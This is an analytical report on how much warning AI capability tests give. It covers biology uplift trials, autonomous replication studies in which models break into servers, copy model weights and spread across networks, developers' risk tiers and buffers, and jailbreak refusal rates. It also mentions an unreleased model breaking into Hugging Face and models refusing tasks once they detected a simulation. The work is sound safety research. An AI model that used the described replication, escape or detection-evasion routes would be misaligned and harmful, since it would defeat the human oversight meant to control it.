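Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models were from the same generation as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, and their safety filters were switched off.

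Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that stand in for building a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They had equipment and materials, but nobody taught them how to do the experiments.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval: 0.24 to 2.62) |
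| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimated effect on a typical task | | | 1.42 (95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62) |

The result for all three tasks doesn't show that AI was useless. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the interval allows a rate of about 2% to 17% with AI. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected when they chose the sample size.

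It does rule out the large effect that many people expected. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish, compared with 12% of the internet group. If the true rate had been 27%, only four successes among 77 people would have been almost impossible. The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 40% and 30%, though there were only 17 of them.

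Experts had therefore underestimated the gap between the two thresholds. They expected AI to pass the written test years later than it did, and then expected it to help much more in the laboratory than it did.

AI did seem to help people get further. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

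A benefit at one task can easily go unnoticed in the final result. If AI raised success at growing cells from 55% to 69% and changed nothing else, completion of all three tasks would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77.

### Why laboratory work is harder

The usual explanation is tacit skill, which people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. A novice may know that cells should look healthy without knowing what healthy cells look like. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

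But tacit skill explains only part of the gap. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit skill, yet novices did better at it than Hong and colleagues had expected, even without AI. Assembling DNA caused more trouble, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are errors in work done on a computer, so newer models may fix them even if novices' lab skills don't improve. If assembling DNA was the hardest step, the practical threshold could move quickly.

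Novices also have trouble telling good advice from bad. The VCT's questions come from experts, who already know which details matter, while a beginner must first notice the problem and describe it. The difficulty persisted in September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and those who didn't tended to carry them forward.

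In the trial, people who used AI heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. AISI, however, reports that novices in its own laboratory studies succeeded more often when they interacted more with the model. It hasn't given the size of those studies, and determination could explain the result, since more determined people may both ask more questions and work harder.

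A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But a serious attacker could take longer than eight weeks, or learn to use the models better.

### Are the trials out of date?

The AI models tested in a trial are old by the time the results are published. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial by Hong and colleagues, notes in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The results were then published in February 2026, six months after the last session.

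Models have had about 15 months to improve since that session, which amounts to about 18 ECI points at the current pace. If laboratory success rose with the ECI as WeirdML scores do, the AI group's 5% success rate would now be about 19%. If it rose as ARC-AGI scores do, it would be about 72%. Both figures are probably too high, because better models don't give a novice more time or steadier hands. But the range is so wide that we can infer little about the models of late 2026 from the 2025 result.

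After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since earlier forecasters badly underestimated progress on the VCT.

The trial's measurement of how many novices succeed without AI stays useful for longer than the rest of its results. Experts had disagreed about that number, and a future trial can use it as a baseline. Righetti suggests that if a later trial found an improvement of, say, 15 percentage points, people would better understand what it meant.

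Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions. Staff time is scarcer than money, since a team of four worked on the trial full time for more than a year.

Even then, with a new trial every six months and another six months before publication, the latest result would always describe models between six months and a year old. If open-weight models catch up in biology within four to seven months, as they have in hacking, anyone could download a model with a capability before a trial had shown that the capability existed.

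### Experts and the 2026 system cards

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that experts will get dangerous help from AI before novices do. If so, a benefit to novices would be a late warning sign. The trial with novices can't be used to test this, because a model that leaves a beginner confused may still save a virologist weeks of work.

Anthropic's system cards report tests for two risk tiers. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists someone would need to develop new weapons.

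Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether its models have reached CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as if they have. In July 2026 OpenAI likewise treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

The judgment is closer for CB-2. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but said this was "much less clear" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 did reach CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops from a plant disease. Six biologists, three of them plant-disease specialists, each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled in using AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

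With so few teams, the non-specialists could easily have taken the top two places by luck. That would happen one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and it wouldn't be very surprising even if specialist knowledge made some difference. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs.

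Other tests were less alarming. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. In an exercise with Mythos 5, five teams planned a catastrophic attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 didn't reach CB-2 either, citing its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

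All of this evidence is about plans. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also notes that the September judgement depended heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. Such tests are slow and have small samples, so they are hard to turn into a trend like AISI's for hacking.

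### How much warning the gap gives

The gap between written and practical success has lasted long enough to give useful warning. Models outperformed experts on AISI's open-ended questions in early 2024, and about 18 months later they still gave novices no large advantage in the laboratory. A government that responded to the first result by starting an 18-month project, such as better screening of DNA orders, could have finished it in mid-2025.

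Nobody can predict from the written tests when the practical threshold will arrive. Righetti points out that companies used to rely on these tests to rule out danger, since a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one. Now that models beat experts on most of them, higher scores add little information. Step-by-step laboratory results come closest to measuring progress between expert-level answers and the practical threshold, but completing more of the early steps doesn't show how close a novice is to completing the hardest one.

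Waiting for a clear laboratory result would use up most of the warning time. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would miss a doubling of the odds about two times in three, so the effect would probably have to be large before a trial detected it, and publication would take months more.

Acting on the written results also has a drawback, because the safeguards may come years before they are needed. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. It has since relaxed the filters, but in August it acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

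## Autonomous replication: many parts solved, the whole rarely tested

Nobody can safely run the full test of autonomous replication, because a model that passed would be running on the internet outside anyone's control. Researchers instead test the parts separately, or run several together in closed networks. In 2023 models failed most of the parts. By 2026 they could break into a prepared server and start a working copy there, but only in tests where nobody was trying to stop them.

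### The parts and the routes through them

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from METR, defines autonomous replication by what a model must do without help. It must make money, use it to get computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when something fails. The definition leaves out stealing the model from its developer, so that it still applies if someone leaks the model.

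*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from UK AISI, divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running. The first part is already done for an open-weight model, since anyone can download its parameters.

As in any chain of steps, the hardest part sets the threshold, but some parts have alternatives. For example, a model could rent computers, which takes money and often an identity check, or break into them, which takes neither. A model can replicate once it can do every part of at least one route. The table illustrates this with invented ECI thresholds.

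| Part | Renting computers | Breaking into them |
|---|---|---|
| Getting computers | 175 | 155 |
| Setting up a copy | 160 | 160 |
| Keeping it running | 165 | 170 |
| Whole route | 175 | 170 |

This model can replicate at a score of 170, although it can't yet pass an identity check. If scores rise by 14 points a year, a tester who assumed the model had to pass the check before it could replicate would predict replication about four months too late.

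### METR's tests in 2023

METR built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file to carrying out a phishing attack. METR expected that any system able to replicate could complete most or all of them. Between them, the agents completed four of the tasks. None completed the other eight, which included setting up another language model on a rented server. In a task about keeping itself running, one agent issued a command that would have shut down its own software if that software had been on the same machine.

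These tests covered only parts of replication, and Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate. But they couldn't rule it out for the next generation of models, which they described as having perhaps 100 times the effective compute. At the thirtyfold yearly growth estimated earlier, that is about 16 months of progress. To get earlier warning, they had chosen tasks with different kinds of obstacles, so that the scores wouldn't all jump when one ability improved.

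### RepliBench and the trend since 2023

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks, each testing a part of replication, mostly in simulation. AISI ran seven models on it. The best one scored above 50% on 15 families, and above 50% on the hardest version of 9.

Those scores count a part as solved if any of ten attempts works. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of solving the part. It would complete four such parts in a row 6% of the time with ten tries at each, but only about once in 50,000 with one try at each. In a real attempt, a failure might alert someone, so a model might not get ten tries.

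The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simulated identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that kept running or to get past more realistic protections around a model's parameters. Some failures came from models avoiding the work, for example by refusing once they noticed they were in a simulation, so the scores may understate their abilities.

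AISI's trends report follows 11 of the 20 families over time. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. At that pace, a score would take just under two years to go from 20% to 80%, which is slow enough for anyone following it to notice the rise.

The average combines very different results on the individual parts, though. The leading models of 2025 did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and keeping them running.

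### The "red line" dispute

Researchers at Fudan University in China had already announced that models could replicate. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that two open-weight models copied themselves without human help, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%. They warned that such systems could become an uncontrolled population. Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves, and criticised METR for testing replication only in parts.

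The Fudan test covered a much smaller task from start to finish. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the models already had access to the place where they put the copy. The models didn't have to earn money, break into anything or keep the copy running while someone tried to delete it.

Ordinary computer worms have copied themselves for decades, often against more resistance. According to CleverHans, a machine-learning security group, the 2017 WannaCry worm disrupted infrastructure in 150 countries by using one software flaw. Defenders can stop a worm like that by fixing the flaw. A self-copying AI would be more dangerous if it could then find another way in, but the Fudan test didn't require this. CleverHans has since built a prototype that exploited different flaws as it spread, though in an isolated network with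 common weaknesses.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the second Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Both results can be right, because a model may be able to copy itself onto a machine it controls without being able to get and keep a new machine. The "red line" claim is fair for copying, but we can infer very little from it about survival.

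### From break-in to working copy

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested a longer sequence of steps in 2026. A model had to break into a server, copy an AI model onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own parameters, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

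| Stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the model's files | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the copy | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Got an answer from the copy | 6% | 16% | 81% |

The hardest step changed as models improved. Opus 4 mostly failed to copy the files, while Opus 4.5 usually copied them but couldn't get the copy to work. Opus 4.6 could do both, and the rate of complete success rose from 16% to 81% in three months. If success had risen with capability only as steeply as it does on ARC-AGI, the full nine months of progress would have taken a model from 6% to less than 40%.

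For OpenAI's models, counting only complete successes gives even less warning. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs, so its true success rate was probably below 4%. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in a third of its runs.

If someone had run this test in November 2025, the middle stages would have given about three months' warning before Opus 4.6, but the break-in stage would have given none because Opus 4 already passed it every time. But Air and colleagues published their results in May 2026, three months after Opus 4.6 came out.

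The models also had a lot of help. Air and colleagues told them which server to attack, gave it one easily exploited flaw and no defensive layers, and left login details where real applications rarely keep them. The server already had suitable hardware, so the models didn't have to find or pay for any. The test covered the whole middle of the breaking-in route, but not finding targets beforehand or surviving afterwards.

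A study of an AI worm, described in Import AI, shows a similar pattern. The worm found flaws about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and copied itself 88% of the time, which gives about 37% for the whole sequence. Copying had the highest success rate, and the worm's makers had supplied ready-made tools for that step.

### Would the copies survive?

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, has warned that we are quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also quotes security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks even moderate monitoring could make the results much less frightening. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would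 look suspicious.

Simple arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose a copy makes n attempts to spread before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. It leaves np new copies on average, so the population grows only if

np > 1

Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, copied itself in 33% of Palisade's runs. At that rate, each copy would need more than three attempts, on average, to copy itself once. A larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 6% on the third, and at 6% each copy would need about 17 attempts.

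Air and colleagues found that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that went unnoticed for ten days would have time for hundreds of attempts, but each attempt would need another server that is reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test it. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others across three continents in under three hours, but the researchers had prepared every target.

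Smaller models could run on more machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic on cheap devices and simulated ones. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't combine them. If small models keep improving at the same rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

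The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the limits Anthropic acknowledged. The simulated devices required no login, so copying would probably succeed less often on real ones. They were also too small to run the model in charge of the copying, so Anthropic put that model on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and "engineered" the experiment to succeed.

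Speed is another problem. Anthropic also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the model would need about 74 days to produce 2.5 million tokens, the smaller budget AISI allows for one attempt at a short hacking task. Simpler attacks need fewer tokens, and Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies could double in days. But a slow copy can make fewer attempts before someone removes it.

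In one experiment, however, small models left notes for later copies, and the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A test that follows only one copy could therefore underestimate what a population can do when later copies learn from earlier ones.

### What hacking skill can and can't supply

Better hacking makes it easier to break into computers and to steal a closed model's parameters from its developer, so the rapid gains on cyber ranges in 2026 have probably brought both parts of autonomous replication closer. Models from several developers also entered real outside systems during tests that year. Hacking skill should help copies stay hidden too, but in Irregular's tests, avoiding detection was the skill that barely improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

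Other parts depend more on the outside world. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed identity checks for cloud computing among the steps that models couldn't reliably pass. AISI had expected better image generators to help models with such checks. But even if the models don't change, cloud providers can make this step harder by tightening the checks, and a human accomplice can make it easier by passing them for the model.

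*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents may soon be able to pay for their own operation, and notes that people already use agents to trade and do freelance work. This doesn't show that an agent can earn more than its computing costs, though an agent that runs on stolen computers may not need to.

Someone who deliberately releases a self-copying model can supply its parameters, the first machine and the instructions. A closed model acting alone would first have to copy its own parameters out of its developer's systems. Replication after deliberate release therefore probably requires a less capable model, and an open-weight model could reach that level while a more capable closed model remained under its developer's control.

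### How much warning partial scores give

RepliBench appeared in spring 2025, about ten months before Opus 4.6, so a government that acted on it would have had that long before a released model could usually get from a break-in to a working copy on an undefended server. The scores showed that models were improving at the parts of replication, but not when they could combine them. Models' failures at identity checks could also have been falsely reassuring, because Palisade's test did not require passing one.

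Partial scores are most useful for ruling out replication, which they can do when models always fail at a part that every route needs. This argument has weakened since 2025 because models now sometimes succeed at each part of the breaking-in route that researchers have tested end to end. The remaining parts are mostly finding suitable machines and surviving on them, which researchers have rarely measured.

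Testers could measure how long copies survive, without releasing anything, by running them in a closed network where a security team tries to remove them. AISI named end-to-end tests with realistic security as a goal when it introduced RepliBench. Such tests could track n as well as p, and would show whether copies were becoming harder to remove while people could still remove them faster than they spread.

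The timing of these tests matters for open-weight models. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and Anthropic published its replication results in October. For about four months, anyone could download the model, but the public didn't know it could complete the simplified test.

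## How much notice OpenAI's and other developers' risk tiers gave

Test results protect people only if someone acts on them, so AI developers wrote safety policies that set out their responses in advance. A developer can also give warning by announcing that a risk tier is near before any model reaches it. OpenAI has published enough dated announcements for us to check how much notice it gave.

### What High and Critical mean

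OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two tiers, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication has no tiers, because OpenAI thinks the risk needs more research first. A High model makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no precedent.

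In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

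The framework requires the main safeguards to be in place before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### From the first notice to Astra's release

| Date | OpenAI's announcement | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Expects upcoming models to reach High in biology | |
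| 17 July 2025 | Treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | 29 days |
| 19 November 2025 | Expects models to reach High in cybersecurity soon | |
| 10 December 2025 | Plans as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity | 21 days |
| 5 February 2026 | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | 57 days |
| 7 August 2026 | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | 183 days |
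| 1 September 2026 | Confirms that Astra is Critical | 25 days |
| Early September 2026 | Begins releasing Astra | Days |

OpenAI gave notice of the biology risk in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, was a little more specific, saying he expected some successors of o3 to reach High, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). The forecast came true 29 days later, when OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*).

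OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3, so it didn't have to build them in those 29 days. They included monitors that block risky answers and human review of suspicious accounts, and OpenAI used that experience to improve them. For anyone outside the company, 29 days was only long enough for simple precautions.

OpenAI gave more notice for cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) predicted in November that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future", and one did 78 days later. OpenAI had good reason to predict this, because its models' success rate on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). By February the company had set up a programme that checks the identity of people who often use the model for advanced security work.

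The Critical tier gave much less notice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, from tests it had run on Astra itself over the previous few days. If Astra already had the capability, the August announcement gave no warning time, and the weeks that followed were access delay.

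OpenAI used those weeks to restrict its own work on Astra. It moved the model into more isolated environments, paused any activity that didn't meet the new security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

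The safeguards for users were also stronger by September. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each such prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring. At launch, Astra refused even to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw, and only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

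OpenAI also slowed development, pausing some reinforcement learning (a late stage of training) for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run until 28 August. But it attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra, so we can't tell how long the risk tier alone would have delayed development.

A more generous count starts with the High classification in February, which gave six months' notice that Critical was the next tier. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, 11 days after saying that Astra might be Critical.

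### How a policy can build in a margin

A developer can get more notice by setting an alert below the level it considers dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company did this for its High tier in cybersecurity. OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each had needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out a whole attack, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark, which it calls a "canary threshold". A model that passes all three tests might still fall short of High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated it as High without being certain that it was.

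The time an alert gives depends on the size of the step in ECI from one model to the next. Suppose a danger begins at an ECI of 180 and a developer sets its alert at 175. At 14 points a year, models take 4.3 months to cover the five points. The table shows what happens with steps of different sizes.

| Scores of successive models | First past the alert | First at the danger level | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
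| 174, 176, 178, 180 | 176 | 180 | 3.4 months |
| 171, 176, 181 | 176 | 181 | 4.3 months |
| 174, 181 | 181 | 181 | None |

A step of more than five points can skip the whole margin, but a six-point step would do so only if the previous model scored between 174 and 175. On the general scale, five points would usually have been enough, since only one of the 13 record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026 gained more than that. Hacking needs a margin of about eight points to cover a jump as large as that of Claude Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of the hacking trend. But with the wider margin, safeguards restrict useful work for seven months before the danger arrives instead of four.

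Developers can also test at fixed intervals of time or computing power. The interval uses up part of the margin, because a model can cross the alert threshold just after one test and nobody will know until the next.

Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the alert and the danger, and for tests every three months. If the buffer refers to effective compute, which grows about thirtyfold a year by the estimate used earlier, it covers a little over six months of growth. Tests every three months would then leave at least three months of notice. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. With the same buffer, that would leave about ten days of notice in the worst case.

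The buffer was also hard to measure. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict such buffers with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but said it might need numerical predictions later. A buffer is most valuable when progress isn't smooth, so this reasoning doesn't fully justify the missing measurements and gives a reason to worry about them.

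By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a less exact rule, which allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous threshold. The July 2026 version says the company can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards "may be sensible" for automated AI research.

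Anthropic has sometimes acted early without a numerical margin. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it was having more trouble ruling out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and it promised to publish a report on sabotage risk for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model was still below the threshold.

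A margin also has to be measured from a clear danger level. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that developers' definitions left a lot of room for interpretation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, had a level for models that could "significantly" help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Two testers could disagree about what counts as significant and so set an alert at different points. Regulation doesn't remove this problem. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier models, but it still relies on the Preparedness Framework to define the most serious risks.

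The remaining method is forecasting. OpenAI's framework calls for work on safeguards to start once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. OpenAI's forecasts for biology and cybersecurity were both correct, but neither gave a date or a probability. "In the near future" could mean one month or twelve, which is too vague for a hospital deciding when to replace its old computers.

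### How weak tests delay detection

An alert is useful only if tests notice when a model crosses it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They put dangerous capabilities on a single scale, *y*, and give the tests at each level a sensitivity, *r*. If the threshold is at *y** and a model's true level is *y*, the chance that testers have missed the crossing is

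P(missed) = e^(−r(y − y*))

This version assumes the tests are equally sensitive at every level. Testers have a 2% chance of missing a model two units past the threshold if the sensitivity is 2, and a 37% chance if it is 0.5.

Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10, with models advancing one unit per time step. The table compares sensitive tests with tests a quarter as sensitive. The delays are averages over the crossings that testers eventually detect.

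| Coverage | Delay, sensitive tests | Delay, insensitive tests | Chance of never detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at all levels, threshold at 5 | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps | Near zero; just under 10% for insensitive tests |
| Very weak above 6, threshold at 5 | Just under 0.5 | 1.27 | About 10%; about 40% for insensitive tests |
| Very weak above 6, threshold well above 6 | About 1 | About 1 | Over 80% for both |

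When coverage is poor, the delay looks shorter for insensitive tests, but only because testers never detect many of the crossings they would otherwise have found late. In this case, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is a more useful measure than the delay.

If each step takes four months, sensitive tests detect the crossing about two months late and insensitive tests about six months late. An alert with a margin of 4.3 months would then leave about two months of notice with sensitive tests and usually none with insensitive ones.

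Bova and colleagues also tried concentrating the good tests above the threshold. When these tests began one unit past it, detection came about one step later, and testers had little idea beforehand how close models were getting. A developer therefore needs good tests below the threshold to show that models are approaching it, as well as above it to detect a model that has jumped past.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms. But OpenAI's tests had a similar gap above the High alert. GPT-5.3-Codex already scored 90% on the consistency test, which left little room to show progress towards Critical. Astra later reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, and OpenAI relied partly on experts who tested the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. Expert assessments like these are hard to repeat often enough to show a trend.

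### Were the tiers early or late?

People who think the tiers worked can point out that OpenAI had safeguards ready each time it released a model in a new tier. Its cyber safeguards took months to build and were in place when GPT-5.3-Codex came out. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High even though it lacked definitive evidence.

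GPT-5.3-Codex may also have been well below the level of real danger. It solved none of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time about seven months later. If the High tier requires a model to carry out whole attacks, OpenAI probably declared that tier early. But the definition also covers models that only automate finding and exploiting flaws, and the benchmark is weaker evidence about that ability.

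The argument that the tiers came late relies on earlier models with similar scores. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* finds that ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier and placed it below the High tier. If ChatGPT agent was dangerous enough to need the High safeguards, o3 may have been too.

GPT-5.3-Codex's test results also differed little from its predecessors'. OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough for a High rating, but it scored 87% on the test of consistency, and the newer model scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, chance could easily produce that gap. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, the general GPT-5.2 model did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex at attacking simulated networks, exploiting flaws and avoiding detection, though it ran with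 different software.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly on OpenAI's own cyber ranges, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. That was a reasonable basis for changing the classification, but an outsider following the other scores would have had trouble predicting the change.

It is also hard to check whether the safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High standard as too vague to show how much assurance is enough. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, on the advice of an internal safety group. The company can therefore judge a safeguard ready on the release date even if it is inadequate.

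When the risk is misuse by outsiders, classifying a model late does limited harm if its safeguards are in place before release, because the developer controls when outsiders get access. OpenAI's High tiers did reasonably well by this standard. For this risk, o3's early safeguards matter more than its label.

That defence doesn't work for dangers that begin inside the company. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI had not classified it as Critical. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for released models at the time would have prevented the break-in, but it wasn't using them in that test. If a model can escape from a test, it is too late to require full safeguards during development only once the model is classified as Critical.

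## The months before open-weight models catch up

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor users, filter their requests and close their accounts. These safeguards stop protecting the public once someone releases an open-weight model with the same abilities, because anyone can run that model privately and remove its restrictions. Researchers have measured this delay best in hacking, where open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed ones in 2026.

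### AISI's comparison in July 2026

AISI measures the lag by finding the older closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on the 70 short tasks it uses for comparisons over time, with five attempts at each task.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These lags are shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

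The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best models when it was released.

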